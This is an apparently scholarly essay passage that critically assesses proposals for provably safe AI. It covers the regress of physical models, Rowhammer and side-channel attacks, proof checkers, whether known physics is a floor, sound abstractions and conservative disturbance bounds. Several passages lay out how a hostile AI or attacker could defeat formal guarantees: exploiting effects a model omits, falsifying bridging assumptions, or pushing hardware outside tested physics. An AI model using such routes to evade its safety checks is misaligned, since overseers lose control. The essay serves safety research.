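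The critics point to how engineers use formal methods now. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory exhaustively checked the design of a navigation computer for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. The check could rule out logical errors in the design under the permitted inputs, but it did not cover the physical landing or the chance of a defective transistor. Makers of self-driving cars likewise apply formal methods to a car's simplified model of the road, and no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, so the critics take its absence as a sign that nobody knows how to produce one.

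The absence is good evidence about current practice, but much weaker evidence about what is possible. Omohundro answered the charge that models are rough, short-lived approximations by pointing to bridges, some of which have stood for centuries. Their designers stayed well inside the known limits of their models, without simulating every atom. This is a fair reply for bridges built by honest engineers. It doesn't cover a builder who follows every design rule while looking for a way to make the bridge fall, because engineers wrote the rules for colleagues who want it to stand.

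### Choosing a level, and watching every effect

Even if models can be good enough, somebody has to choose how detailed they should be. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that such a ship will not lose power for long enough to hit a bridge. The engineer can't prove this from basic physics, because nobody can carry out the calculation for a whole generator and its wiring. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, because the symbol for a power source stands for something that never fails.

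There are sensible levels between these two, such as a model of components and their known faults. But whoever chooses one has to decide which faults to include, and dirty fuel or skipped maintenance may not appear at that level at all. Unlike the regress, this objection does not require an endless series of levels. Even if physics had a lowest level that scientists understood perfectly, the engineer still could not use it to prove anything about the ship. The objection counts most against the hope of an exact model, since a conservative bound on the generator's behaviour would not require an exact calculation.

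Omohundro responded to the ship example by changing what the proof should establish. He accepted that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and proposed to bound their probability and limit the damage. The blogger egdaylight, who also holds that proofs are about a model of the running system and never the system itself, recommends using several complementary models of the same program. A second model may include an effect that the first omits, but using several models gives no protection against effects that they all omit.

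A more radical argument is that no machine can keep track of all the physical side effects of its own hardware. Control requires detecting a harmful effect and correcting it. Each circuit disturbs its surroundings in countless small ways, so monitoring one circuit takes many others, and those have side effects that also need monitoring. Some natural and social systems amplify a tiny disturbance into a large one. An advanced AI could therefore never contain all its own effects, however intelligent it became.

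The first part of this argument is plausible, since no set of sensors could record every effect of its own operation. But the conclusion follows only if safety requires tracking every effect, and engineers often avoid having to. Time protection on seL4 resets the state inside the processor core without first finding out what it was. Ordinary logic gates treat any voltage within a certain range as a 1 and produce a fresh 1 at the output, so small disturbances die out instead of growing. Rowhammer shows that a similar margin can fail when someone disturbs it repeatedly. An engineer therefore has to show that the margin is wide enough for the worst disturbance an attacker can cause, which is hard but much easier than tracking every electron.

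### The experience of provable security

Cryptographers have long written proofs about adversaries. In the branch called provable security, they define what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, then prove that no such attacker can succeed, usually assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. The proof covers only the attackers and breaks that the definitions describe.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed formal models of security as part of a programme to rebuild software, hardware and even voting systems with proofs. A commenter on the article, whose experience in cryptography was by their own account more than ten years old, objected that cryptographers had taken decades to define and refine concepts that seemed much simpler than attacks by AI systems. The history of masked circuits fits this objection. Fifteen years passed between the probing model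 of 2003 and the robust version that allowed for glitches, and those definitions covered only one kind of leak, in circuits of a well-understood type.

One of the smaller projects Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Commenters asked what counts as picking. A key-shaped tool with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors might count, while a robot arm that takes the real key from the owner's pocket probably should not. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that decides whether the key is right, so that someone probing the keyhole learns nothing about the correct pattern. With this design, the proof would not have to list every possible tool, but it would still need a physical model of what an attacker can sense or move through the keyhole.

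Cryptographers eventually settled many of their definitions, so their experience does not show that good definitions are impossible. It does count against quick timetables such as Goldhaber and Omohundro's optimistic scenario, in which AI systems replace much of the world's flawed software from 2025 onwards. Better theorem provers can speed up the proofs, but a prover working from a poor definition of the attacker will produce valid theorems that offer little protection.

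### Who checks the checker

People sometimes confuse the regress of levels with a regress of verifiers. A verifier that certifies an AI is itself a program and may contain mistakes, so someone must verify it with a second program, which then needs a third. If people can trust each verifier only after another has approved it, they never have grounds to trust the first certificate.

This regress has a good practical answer, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Smith's example, finding two factors of 5,332,114 may take some searching, but anyone can check 2 × 2,666,057 with a single multiplication, no matter who found it or how. Similarly, the program that searches for a formal proof can be enormous and unreliable, or even an AI that nobody trusts, but it has to write out its result in small steps that each apply one of a short list of rules. One rule might allow the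 step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A checker confirms that each step matches a rule and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

Because the list of rules is short, the checker can be small enough for people to read in full. Different teams can also write checkers in different programming languages and run them on different machines, so that a false certificate is accepted only if all the checkers make the same mistake. Some doubt remains, because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so confidence in the rules rests partly on long mathematical experience. But the chain of verifiers ends at something people can inspect, and few critics of guaranteed-safe AI would see the main danger there.

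A perfect checker would not help end the regress of levels. It establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated description of the machine, and its result would be the same if that description were false. It would correctly accept the 2003 theorem about masked circuits, even though the manufactured gates would still leak information through glitches. Independent checkers help against a physical attack on one of the checking machines, because the attacker would have to corrupt the others as well, but they would all use the same description of the circuit and so would not detect an error in it.

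### What the argument still has to show

The regress argument needs omissions that matter, while the critics' general arguments establish only that there are omissions. If P is the safety property that someone has proved, the two claims are:

1. For every model, there is some effect that the model omits.
2. For every model, there is some omitted effect that can make P fail in the real machine.

The second claim does not follow from the first, and Smith himself drew the distinction. He wrote that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways, but that the Thule model failed in a way that was "crucial and relevant". His example of a hospital blueprint shows that a real lower level can be harmless to omit. The blueprint leaves out how proteins are arranged in the wood of the beams. That arrangement may affect the wood's strength, but if the architect uses a safe figure for the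 strength of the beams, the blueprint can show that the roof will hold without describing the proteins.

Recorded attacks support the second claim for real computers, but extending it to every possible model means generalizing from a few levels.

Even the second claim would leave room for a useful guarantee. Suppose that the levels never end, that the first omitted level has a one in 1,000 chance of making P fail, and that each further level has a tenth of the chance of the level above it. The total chance of failure is then at most

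0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 + … = 0.00111…,

or 1 in 900. The regress is endless, yet the risk stays small because the terms shrink so quickly. To show that no useful guarantee is possible, a critic needs a reason to think that deeper effects do not become rarer or weaker in this way.

An adversary who can cause rare effects on demand would provide that reason. The argument therefore needs a stronger version of its premise about adversaries:

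3. For every model, some adversary that the guarantee is meant to cover can find an omitted effect that makes P fail, and can produce it with the access and equipment it has.

Mechanical engineers have reliable models of how steel bends, but Omohundro points out that these models no longer apply if an adversary can interfere with the manufacture of steel beams and weaken them in a chosen way. He concludes that formal models must include such threats to their own assumptions. Another example, from the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's article, is the rounding errors in a language model's calculations, which vary with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. These errors do little harm if they behave randomly. A commenter argued that an adversary who controlled them could influence the model's behaviour to a dangerous extent, but considered it reasonable to assume that nobody controls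 them. In both examples the physics is the same with or without an adversary, and the danger depends on who controls the omitted effect.

The plausibility of the third premise depends on which adversaries the guarantee covers. Omohundro accepts that every formal security claim is relative to a class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he proposes the widest possible class, any agent that obeys the laws of physics, which makes the problem hardest to solve. A guarantee against people who can only send messages over a network is more modest, and such people cannot exploit most low-level effects. But Hertzbleed worked over a network, so it is hard to be sure which effects they can exploit.

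Adversaries also have incomplete models, but this hinders them less than it hinders defenders. A defender must account for every relevant effect, while an attacker needs only one and can look for it by trial and error. Smith observed that people often learn how good a model is by acting on it, and an attacker with access to the machine can learn this way without a theory of why an attack works. But trial and error can reveal only effects that exist and that the attacker can produce. The regress argument cannot establish whether any such effects exist below device physics, because that is a question about physics.

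## The claim that known physics is a floor

Proponents of provable safety think that physics can end the regress. Omohundro has said that people have only two absolute guarantees against a hostile AI, mathematical proof and the laws of physics, because even the most powerful system cannot prove a falsehood or break a physical law. If physicists already know every law that matters to a chip, a proof that starts from those laws need not account for any lower level.

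Tegmark and Omohundro add that if our universe were a computer simulation, faster-than-light travel would still be provably impossible inside it. But that would hold only while the computer running it worked properly. Inhabitants who could disturb its memory might bypass their own physics, much as Rowhammer bypasses the rules of a program. Anyone who treats known physics as a floor therefore needs a reason to believe that nothing beneath the known laws can affect an ordinary machine.

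An appeal to known physics can involve three different claims:

1. Physicists know all the laws that matter to machines and people on Earth.
2. Engineers can derive the behaviour of large objects from those laws.
3. Engineers know the present state of an object well enough to apply the derivation to it.

Knowing the laws would be enough to contradict the premise that every model omits a lower level that matters, because a model written using those laws would not omit one. A safety proof about an actual machine also needs the derivation and at least some knowledge of the machine's state.

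### Why undiscovered particles should not matter

The physicist Sean Carroll defended the claim about laws in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He calls these laws the Core Theory, a name he took from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It combines the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's general relativity. Carroll argues that it completely describes the physics underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. His claim excludes places with extreme gravity, such as black holes, and covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV), far above the less than 10 eV involved in a chemical bond.

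The argument relies on effective field theory, a way of describing nature at one scale without knowing what happens at smaller ones. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) gives historical examples. Newton could explain the motion of the planets without knowing what was inside them, and quantum mechanics needs only the mass and electric charge of an atomic nucleus. An effective field theory applies below some energy Λ, the cutoff. Physics above the cutoff affects physics below it only through the values of the theory's parameters, which experimenters can measure.

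This works only if the theory has enough parameters. Steven Weinberg stressed in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* that physicists must include every term the theory's symmetries allow, rather than assume the equations are simple. Any undiscovered heavy particle's effect at low energy is then some combination of these terms. Some of the terms set familiar quantities such as the electron's mass, and the measured values already include any contribution from unknown particles. The remaining terms become smaller as the energy E of a process falls further below Λ.

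A force carried by a heavy particle shows how quickly they shrink. Suppose that two electrons exchange a particle of mass M and pass momentum q between them. In units that express mass and momentum as energies, the strength of the effect is proportional to g²/(q² + M²), where g measures how strongly the exchanged particle couples to electrons. The ordinary electric force comes from exchanging photons, which have no mass, so its strength is proportional to e²/q², where e is the electron's charge. If M is much larger than q, then

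new force ÷ electric force ≈ (g²/e²) × (q/M)².

If g equals e, with E = 10 eV for q and Λ = 10¹¹ eV for M, the ratio is (10/10¹¹)² = (10⁻¹⁰)² = 10⁻²⁰. Electrons in atoms exchange momenta of a few thousand eV, which raises the ratio to around 10⁻¹⁵. In both cases, random thermal motion in a memory cell disturbs its electrons far more than the new force could.

A tiny effect can still be noticeable if nothing else produces it. The particles that carry the weak nuclear force have masses just below 10¹¹ eV, so this force hardly affects chemistry, but it does make some nuclei decay. An undiscovered heavier particle might likewise allow a process that known physics forbids, such as proton decay. Physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, so if protons decay at all, they do so too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

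Light particles need a separate argument because the factor (q/M)² does not make their effects small. Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a feature of quantum field theory. If two electrons can exchange a particle, then an electron and its antiparticle can produce that particle when they collide, and the same coupling g determines how often this happens. Physicists have studied such collisions for decades and would have seen a light particle that acted on electrons strongly enough to change chemistry.

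A force might be too weak to appear in colliders but add up over all the atoms in a large body, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for such a fifth force by measuring tiny attractions between weights. Their results show that, at distances down to a fraction of a millimetre, any new force has to be weaker than gravity, which is far too weak to disturb a transistor. The limits are looser at shorter distances, but a force with such a short range cannot add up over a large body.

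Undiscovered particles therefore have to be very heavy or interact very weakly with ordinary matter. Dark matter may consist of such particles. Its gravity shapes galaxies, but nobody has confirmed that it affects any instrument on Earth.

Carroll's argument matters to the regress because it gives a reason why deeper levels would have weaker effects. The endless series of failure probabilities described earlier added up to only 1 in 900 because each was a tenth of the one before. Similarly, endlessly many levels could lie below the Core Theory without making any practical difference to a chip.

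### Objections from physics and philosophy

Carroll discusses loopholes in his argument and does not call it a proof. It assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework for everything below the cutoff. Weinberg gave a reason to expect this. He thought that if a quantum theory agrees with special relativity and makes distant experiments independent of each other at low energies and large distances, it will very likely look like a quantum field theory at low energies, however different it is at high ones. He admitted that he had argued for this only within a standard method of approximation, and that string theory was a counterexample to the stronger claim that the final theory must be a quantum field theory.

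*Spacetime emergence* (2024) raises a related objection, that physicists have no underlying theory to justify describing the Core Theory as the low-energy part of some unspecified quantum field theory. If they had a complete high-energy theory, they could derive a low-energy theory from it and calculate what the heavy particles contribute. But they built the Core Theory from measurements at accessible energies. The estimate of 10⁻²⁰ is open to this objection because, if the physics above the cutoff is not described by the kind of theory physicists expect, its effects might not shrink with powers of E/Λ.

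Experiments make this less worrying because they test the Core Theory directly, whatever lies above it. Wilczek wrote in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested its equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires. An unexpected effect from above the cutoff would have to be large enough to matter in a machine yet not show up in any of those tests.

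Most precise tests use simple systems, though, such as single atoms or pairs of colliding particles. The physicist Don Page objected in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. In a 2024 online discussion with Omohundro, one participant similarly argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or manufacturing, so nobody would notice if it were wrong. The participant added that scientists often recognise a theory's errors only after they have a better theory, citing Newton's theory of gravity. But astronomers had identified an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit by 1859, more than fifty years before general relativity accounted for it.

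A law that appears only in large or complicated objects would still have to act on their electrons and nuclei. Another participant argued that almost any such effect would violate a principle that physicists have tested very precisely. For example, the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to about one part in 10²¹. This argument makes hidden laws of complexity unlikely but does not exclude them, because it covers only the kinds of law that physicists know how to write down. Page's objection matters more for a guarantee about people than for one about memory chips.

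Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003) that there is no good evidence for a lowest level. Physicists have repeatedly found smaller parts inside things they had taken to be basic, and they might never reach the last of them. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* describes a similar view within physics, that there is only an endless tower of effective theories, each with its own laws. Carroll can accept both views, since he does not claim that the Core Theory is fundamental. A floor for a safety proof only has to be a level below which nothing affects the machine.

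An adversary might instead try to push a machine outside the range where the Core Theory has been tested. One participant in the 2024 discussion noted that cosmic rays constantly carry very high energies into ordinary surroundings. Omohundro replied that most of them have between 10⁶ and 10⁹ eV, well within the tested range. The rare exceptions would be extremely hard for an attacker to reproduce; the Large Hadron Collider needs a 27-kilometre ring to reach about 10¹³ eV. He still thought a hostile AI would look for flaws in accepted physics. He wanted infrastructure that could detect attempts to leave the tested range and that people could update if physicists learned something new.

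Physicists have a strong case that they know the laws relevant to machines that operate at ordinary energies. Most attackers would do no better searching for a new force than for an unusual arrangement of known ones.

### A stack of models

Nobody can prove that a chip is safe by solving the equations of the Core Theory for it. Describing the quantum state of *n* particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a transistor contains far more than 300 particles.

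Omohundro proposes a stack of models instead. Physicists have separate theories of fluids, elastic solids and plasmas, and each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. He holds that experiments and formal arguments ground these models in fundamental physics. He points to researchers writing parts of physics and chemistry in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For self-driving cars, he wants formal models of the dynamics at every level, and he wants manufacturers to provide certificates that a computer can check.

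The links between levels are still a research problem. Tegmark and Omohundro write that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system. A key challenge, they say, is to bound the error and work out what that error means for the system's behaviour. They want engineers to be able to do this for locks, motors and DNA synthesisers as well as computers, and they suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use.

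Dalrymple and colleagues define what a perfect link would be. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide, and level 4 consists of models that someone has formally verified as "sound abstractions" of fundamental physics. Leaving out probabilities, a model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one if it meets this condition:

If *s* represents *x*, and *x* can change into *x′*, then *s* can change into some *s′* that represents *x′*.

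Here *x* and *x′* are detailed states, and *s* and *s′* are states of the simpler model. The simpler model can therefore match every possible step of the detailed one. Such links can be chained. If a circuit model is a sound abstraction of a transistor model, and the transistor model is a sound abstraction of the Core Theory, then the circuit model is also a sound abstraction of the Core Theory. An engineer could prove a safety property for the circuit without mentioning electrons, and it would hold for the physical device. But if one link fails, the chain no longer supports any model above that link. Dalrymple and colleagues call the approach very ambitious and expect the immense computation required to be one of the main obstacles.

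### Does the freezing of water follow from the Standard Model?

The 2024 discussion used the freezing point of water as a test case for how good the existing links are. One participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, argued that a hypothetical computer with unlimited power could calculate it correctly from the Standard Model and weak gravity, with no adjustable numbers.

The participant considered the forces in turn. The weak nuclear force and the gravity between molecules have no relevant effect on freezing. The strong nuclear force holds nuclei together. Physicists can calculate the proton's mass from the Standard Model with a supercomputer, but the participant believed that such calculations could handle only about two protons or neutrons at once, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Physicists therefore use an approximate model in which protons and neutrons are the basic units. Quantum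 electrodynamics describes what remains, nuclei, electrons and light, with great accuracy. Two very different measurements of its main constant agree to one part in 10⁸, and its predictions for helium match experiment to within parts per million. Simulations based on the same principles reproduce many properties of bulk materials.

The participant admitted that accuracy declines at every step, but thought physicists understand how. They know what each approximation leaves out and why, and can check it with a slightly more accurate calculation. This is why they can know that gravity between molecules makes no difference to freezing without including it in a simulation.

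Researchers might adjust their approximations until they get the answer they already know. The participant replied to this concern with the example of band gaps, the energies that electrons need before a semiconductor conducts. For decades, the standard method gave values that were too small. Everyone in the field knew this, and most researchers rejected special corrections that would have hidden the error. The example is good evidence of honesty, but it also shows how inaccurate a calculation from basic principles can be. For silicon, common versions of the method give about half the measured value, so chip designers use the measured value instead.

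Another participant objected that the links between levels are local and made for particular uses. Engineers simplify physics differently for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and have no general method for moving from one level to the next. They often fit the higher-level model to measurements instead of deriving it, which can make it more accurate. Where they lack a good model of some effect, they build in large margins so that it does no harm. The participant doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could predict Ice VII, a high-pressure form of ice. The participant thought this reliance on observation would be "the death of anything like formal verification".

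The two participants disagreed less than it seemed. The defender of the calculation was talking about what follows from the laws, while the sceptic was mainly talking about what people can work out from them. The defender also said that the sceptic was probably right about formal verification. A third participant pointed out that Carroll claims only that physicists understand one level in one limited regime. That claim can be true even if physicists need many further approximations to describe water.

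The sceptic has the better case on this question, because a proof needs a derivation that somebody can carry out. The other participant's point about known errors is still useful, because engineers who know that a method always gives too small a value may be able to use its result as a lower bound. Margins based on experience are less reliable in a proof, because they allow for disturbances that engineers have already met, while an attacker can try to create new ones.

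### Assumptions that connect the levels

Some links also need assumptions that do not follow from the lower-level laws. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann used the collisions between gas molecules to derive how a gas settles into equilibrium. He had to assume molecular chaos, meaning that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated before they collide, which Newton's laws do not guarantee. Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876 that reversing every molecule's velocity at the same instant would send the gas back the way it came, away from equilibrium. Boltzmann's result therefore depends on the state of the gas as well as on the laws.

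For an ordinary gas, molecular chaos is an excellent assumption, because nobody can arrange the velocities of so many molecules. In other systems people can undo apparent disorder, as Erwin Hahn showed in 1950 with atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. The nuclei started out spinning in step, then fell out of step until their combined signal disappeared. A radio pulse brought them back into step, and the signal returned. A model that treated the signal as permanently lost would describe the sample correctly until somebody applied the pulse.

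A similar assumption arises in quantum physics. Large objects seem to follow classical laws because of decoherence, the process by which interactions with air, light and other surroundings spread delicate quantum relationships too widely for anyone to recover. An engineer who models a switch as either open or closed assumes that decoherence has occurred and that nobody can reverse it. That assumption is safe for a light switch, but people who build quantum computers work hard to prevent decoherence.

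In a formal stack of models, assumptions like these would appear as extra axioms between the levels. An adversary could make such an axiom false without breaking any physical law, by preparing a state that the axiom excludes. A security proof therefore has to show that the adversary it covers cannot prepare such a state, which depends on the adversary's equipment and access as well as on physics.

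### What the laws do not say about the present

Physical laws describe how a state changes, so a prediction also needs a starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer such facts from data and observation, with conservative allowances for what remains uncertain. Some of this uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that no single probability is justified. A verifier can handle it by requiring safety under every model in a set.

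They also require the specification to keep the system within the domain where current theories are known to be accurate. A verifier can check this only if the world model includes the starting conditions of everything that might push the system out of that domain.

Small uncertainties about the present can also grow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) explains that chaos makes some predictions unreliable however intelligent the predictor is, and that these seem to include predictions of some facts about human brains. Suppose an error in an object's position doubles every second. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to a metre in about 33 seconds. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately delays this by only about 3.3 seconds.

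Omohundro replied to a similar concern about complex systems that a proof does not have to predict every movement. His example was a weight on a spring. If *m* is the mass of the weight, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* its distance from the resting position, then without friction the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The term ½mv² cannot be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2E/k). Someone who knows only an upper limit on the energy can therefore say how far the weight will ever travel, without knowing where it is now.

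This greatly reduces the information about the present state that a proof requires, but the proof still depends on the energy limit, which an adversary who can push the weight can exceed. Another participant doubted that complex systems built from neural networks would have such convenient properties. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and proposed proving only that they stay within set constraints.

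### A physical model of Rowhammer

Omohundro's remedy for Rowhammer illustrates how some of the three claims can hold without the others. Omohundro wants a formal electrodynamic model of the memory chip that can be used to derive a provable description of every access pattern that flips bits. Software could then avoid those patterns on existing chips. New chips would ideally be designed so that they provably behave like the digital memory programmers assume.

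Electrons in a memory cell have energies far below 10¹¹ eV, and nobody has reason to think that an undiscovered force flips the bits. Deriving the flips from known laws is harder, and the leading model at first got the direction of some flips wrong. The corrected simulations match the chips that researchers measured, but this does not prove that the model covers every memory access pattern.

The present state may be the hardest part, because the defects that trap electrons differ from one chip to the next. Even with perfect equations, a proof about a particular chip would need the locations of its defects, or the worst arrangement the factory could produce. Engineers cannot derive either from physical law, so they would have to inspect chips or control how the factory makes them.

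Other researchers have tried to leave the physics out. Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, give a mathematical account of how programs behave when accessing memory can flip bits elsewhere. Their account takes as an input a probabilistic model of the faults, which can vary widely, and does not describe the inside of the chip. They prove that if protected data are physically separate from the rows an attacker can disturb, a program that has noninterference without Rowhammer keeps it under every fault model the framework allows. An engineer can rely on this result without predicting which bits will flip, but has to show that the separation is wide enough on the actual chip. The Half-Double attack, which flipped bits two rows away, showed that one row of separation may not be enough.

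## Conservative over-approximation as a way to stop the descent

Berger and Naseredini's proof covers every fault model their framework allows, so they did not have to predict which memory bits would flip. Engineers can treat other unknown physics in the same way. Even if they cannot describe a lower level exactly, they may be able to bound how strongly it disturbs the level above, and then prove safety for every disturbance within that bound. If the bound is correct, the proof doesn't need a model of the lower level.

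### How safety carries over from a model to a machine

In formal verification, a safety property is a requirement that some event never happens, such as "the robot arm never enters the space where a person stands." A trace is a step-by-step record of a system's outputs during one run. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at a definite step, and the trace up to that step is enough to prove the violation.

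Suppose every trace of the real system is also a trace of the model, a condition computer scientists call trace inclusion. If a verifier then proves that no trace of the model contains the forbidden event, the real system cannot produce that event either. The model may have many extra traces that the real system never follows. These don't weaken the guarantee, but they can make the verifier reject a safe system.

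Nobody can compare traces one at a time, because there are usually infinitely many. A simulation relation replaces this comparison with a check on single steps. It pairs states of the real system with states of the model so that three conditions hold:

1. Every starting state of the real system has a partner among the model's starting states.
2. Partners produce the same output.
3. If *x* and *s* are partners and *x* can change into *x′*, then *s* can change into some *s′* that is a partner of *x′*.

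The third condition is the one Dalrymple and colleagues require of a sound abstraction of physics. Together, the three conditions imply trace inclusion. For any run of the real system, the first condition supplies a model state to start from, and the third supplies a new model state each time the real system takes a step. Because partner states produce the same output, the model's run has the same trace. The model does not have to resemble the mechanism inside the machine, so it could describe a circuit merely by allowing any output voltage within a certain range.

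Lützow and colleagues distinguish three strengths of conformance. Reachset conformance, the relation used for the robot arm, requires only that the model's possible outputs at each moment include the real ones. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs, and simulation conformance requires the internal states as well.

Their example of a pendulum at rest shows why the difference matters. A disturbance moves the pendulum to an angle of either *a* or −*a*, and it is still there one step later. A model that records only the possible angles at each step allows both angles at both steps, so it also allows the pendulum to jump from *a* to −*a*. Such a model still supports a proof that the angle never exceeds *a*, but a proof that the pendulum stays on one side would need trace conformance. Stronger relations carry over more properties, but they generally require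 the model to allow more behaviour that the real system never shows.

### A bound on a disturbed system

Consider a controller that keeps a chemical tank at a set temperature. Let *x* be the difference from that temperature in degrees, measured once a minute. Each minute the controller removes a tenth of the difference, and everything else that affects the temperature adds an amount *w*:

x′ = 0.9x + w, where |w| ≤ W.

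If |x| is at most 10W, then |x′| is at most 0.9 × 10W + W = 10W. A tank that starts within 10W of the set temperature therefore stays within 10W. If W is 0.1, that tank is never more than 1 degree off, so a verifier can certify a specification that allows 2 degrees.

The proof covers any cause of *w*, such as an open lid, a faulty heater or an electrical disturbance in the controller's transistors, as long as the combined effect on the temperature stays within the bound. Even an error in the equation can count as a disturbance. Suppose the controller removes only a twentieth of the difference, so the first term should be 0.95x. The missing 0.05x is at most 0.1 while the tank is within 2 degrees. If the other disturbances add at most 0.1, the tank still stays within the limit, because 0.95 × 2 + 0.1 = 2.

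Now suppose the original equation is right, but an effect the engineer overlooked can raise |w| to 0.3. The true bound is then 3 degrees, so the certified limit of 2 degrees is wrong. If the tank starts at the set temperature and an attacker holds *w* at 0.3, the difference after *n* minutes is 3(1 − 0.9ⁿ) degrees, which passes 2 degrees in the eleventh minute. If *w* instead switched at random between 0.3 and −0.3, the disturbances would mostly cancel and the difference would typically be about 0.7 degrees. Operators could then watch the tank for a long time without noticing that the limit was unsafe.

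For this specification, the entire regress reduces to one claim, that |w| never exceeds 0.2. The model can omit any number of lower levels, and the proof still holds if their combined disturbance cannot exceed that bound. A critic now has to argue that someone can cause a disturbance larger than 0.2, which is much harder than pointing out that the model omits something.

The engineer can also change the machine to make the claim easier to justify. If the controller leaves a fraction *a* of the difference each minute, the bound becomes W/(1 − a). A controller that removes half the difference keeps the tank within 2W, so it meets the same specification if |w| stays below 1.

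### Evidence for the size of the disturbance

The most direct way to justify W is to measure the machine and calculate the smallest disturbances that cover every recorded run, as Lützow and colleagues do. In one simulation, the pendulum was 5 per cent longer than in the model, and the calculation enlarged the disturbances to cover the error.

Their theory also shows how far such measurements support predictions. The pendulum model has five sizes to set, such as the largest error in the starting angle. After 500 recorded runs, the researchers can be more than 99.9999 per cent confident that the model will cover at least 95 per cent of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. For *d* sizes and *n* runs, the average chance that the model fails to cover a new run is at most d/(n + 1), so the pendulum would need about 5 million runs to bring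 that bound down to one in a million. When the researchers repeated the identification 2,400 times, coverage fell below the level guaranteed with 99 per cent confidence five times, fewer than the 24 the theory allows.

These guarantees do not cover an attacker, who does not draw disturbances from the distribution the engineers sampled. Even if the engineers deliberately record harsher conditions, the guarantee applies only to the distribution they designed. In the tank example, a million ordinary minutes would be poor evidence about whether someone could hold *w* at 0.3, though they would be good evidence about accidents.

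Tang and Althoff (2024) applied the approach to physical robots in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*. They modelled robots that touch objects, where contact changes the motion abruptly. They added uncertainty to the motion and to the switches between its phases, and calculated how much they needed to enclose the recordings from two robots. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* adds the condition that the verifier's method of computing reachable sets must be at least as loose as the method that established conformance. A tighter method might exclude behaviour that the real machine has already shown.

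Engineers can also add a margin that goes beyond the measurements. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends this when a design changes late, for instance because a supplier replaces a component. Engineers enlarge the uncertainty, then recalibrate it on the new hardware. Until they recalibrate, the margin depends on their judgement of how different the new component could be.

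The same work proves that models of separate parts remain conformant when engineers connect them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For a machine with ten parts, each available in three versions, engineers would therefore need to analyse only 30 versions of parts instead of 59,049 possible configurations. The researchers demonstrated the method on a car's brake system, including a hydraulic unit that they knew only from its inputs and outputs.

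The theorem covers only the connections that the engineers have described and does not rule out others. In both Rowhammer and the coupling between masked shares, parts that designers had treated as separate influenced each other. To use the theorem against an attacker, engineers would also have to bound every unintended influence between parts. Physical law might supply such a bound, for example by limiting how much heat a power supply can deliver, and that limit would apply to attackers too.

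### Secrecy that disappears in a more exact system

Trace inclusion preserves requirements that apply to each run separately, but secrecy depends on how runs compare. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because a single run cannot show whether the output would have been the same with a different secret.

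A system refines a model if all its traces are also traces of the model. A real machine therefore refines any over-approximation of it. Consider a model that holds one secret bit and may output either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. It has four possible runs:

| Secret | Output | Possible in the model? | Possible in a machine that outputs its secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
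| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who knows only what is possible in the model learns nothing about the secret from the output, because either output could occur with either secret. The machine in the last column refines the model, since both of its runs are possible in the model, but its output always reveals the secret. A verifier could correctly certify that the model keeps its secret, but the certificate would not show that the machine does.

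Possibilistic noninterference, a form of secrecy that concerns only what is possible, fails here. A common version is generalised noninterference, which *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) describes as the requirement that secret inputs do not influence what a low-security user can observe. Formally, for any two runs, a third must combine the secret of the first with the observations of the second. The model has all four combinations, so it passes. The machine fails because the first and last runs require a run with secret 0 and output 1, which does not exist. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) explains that generalised noninterference combines a condition on all runs with a requirement that certain runs exist. Removing runs can therefore violate it.

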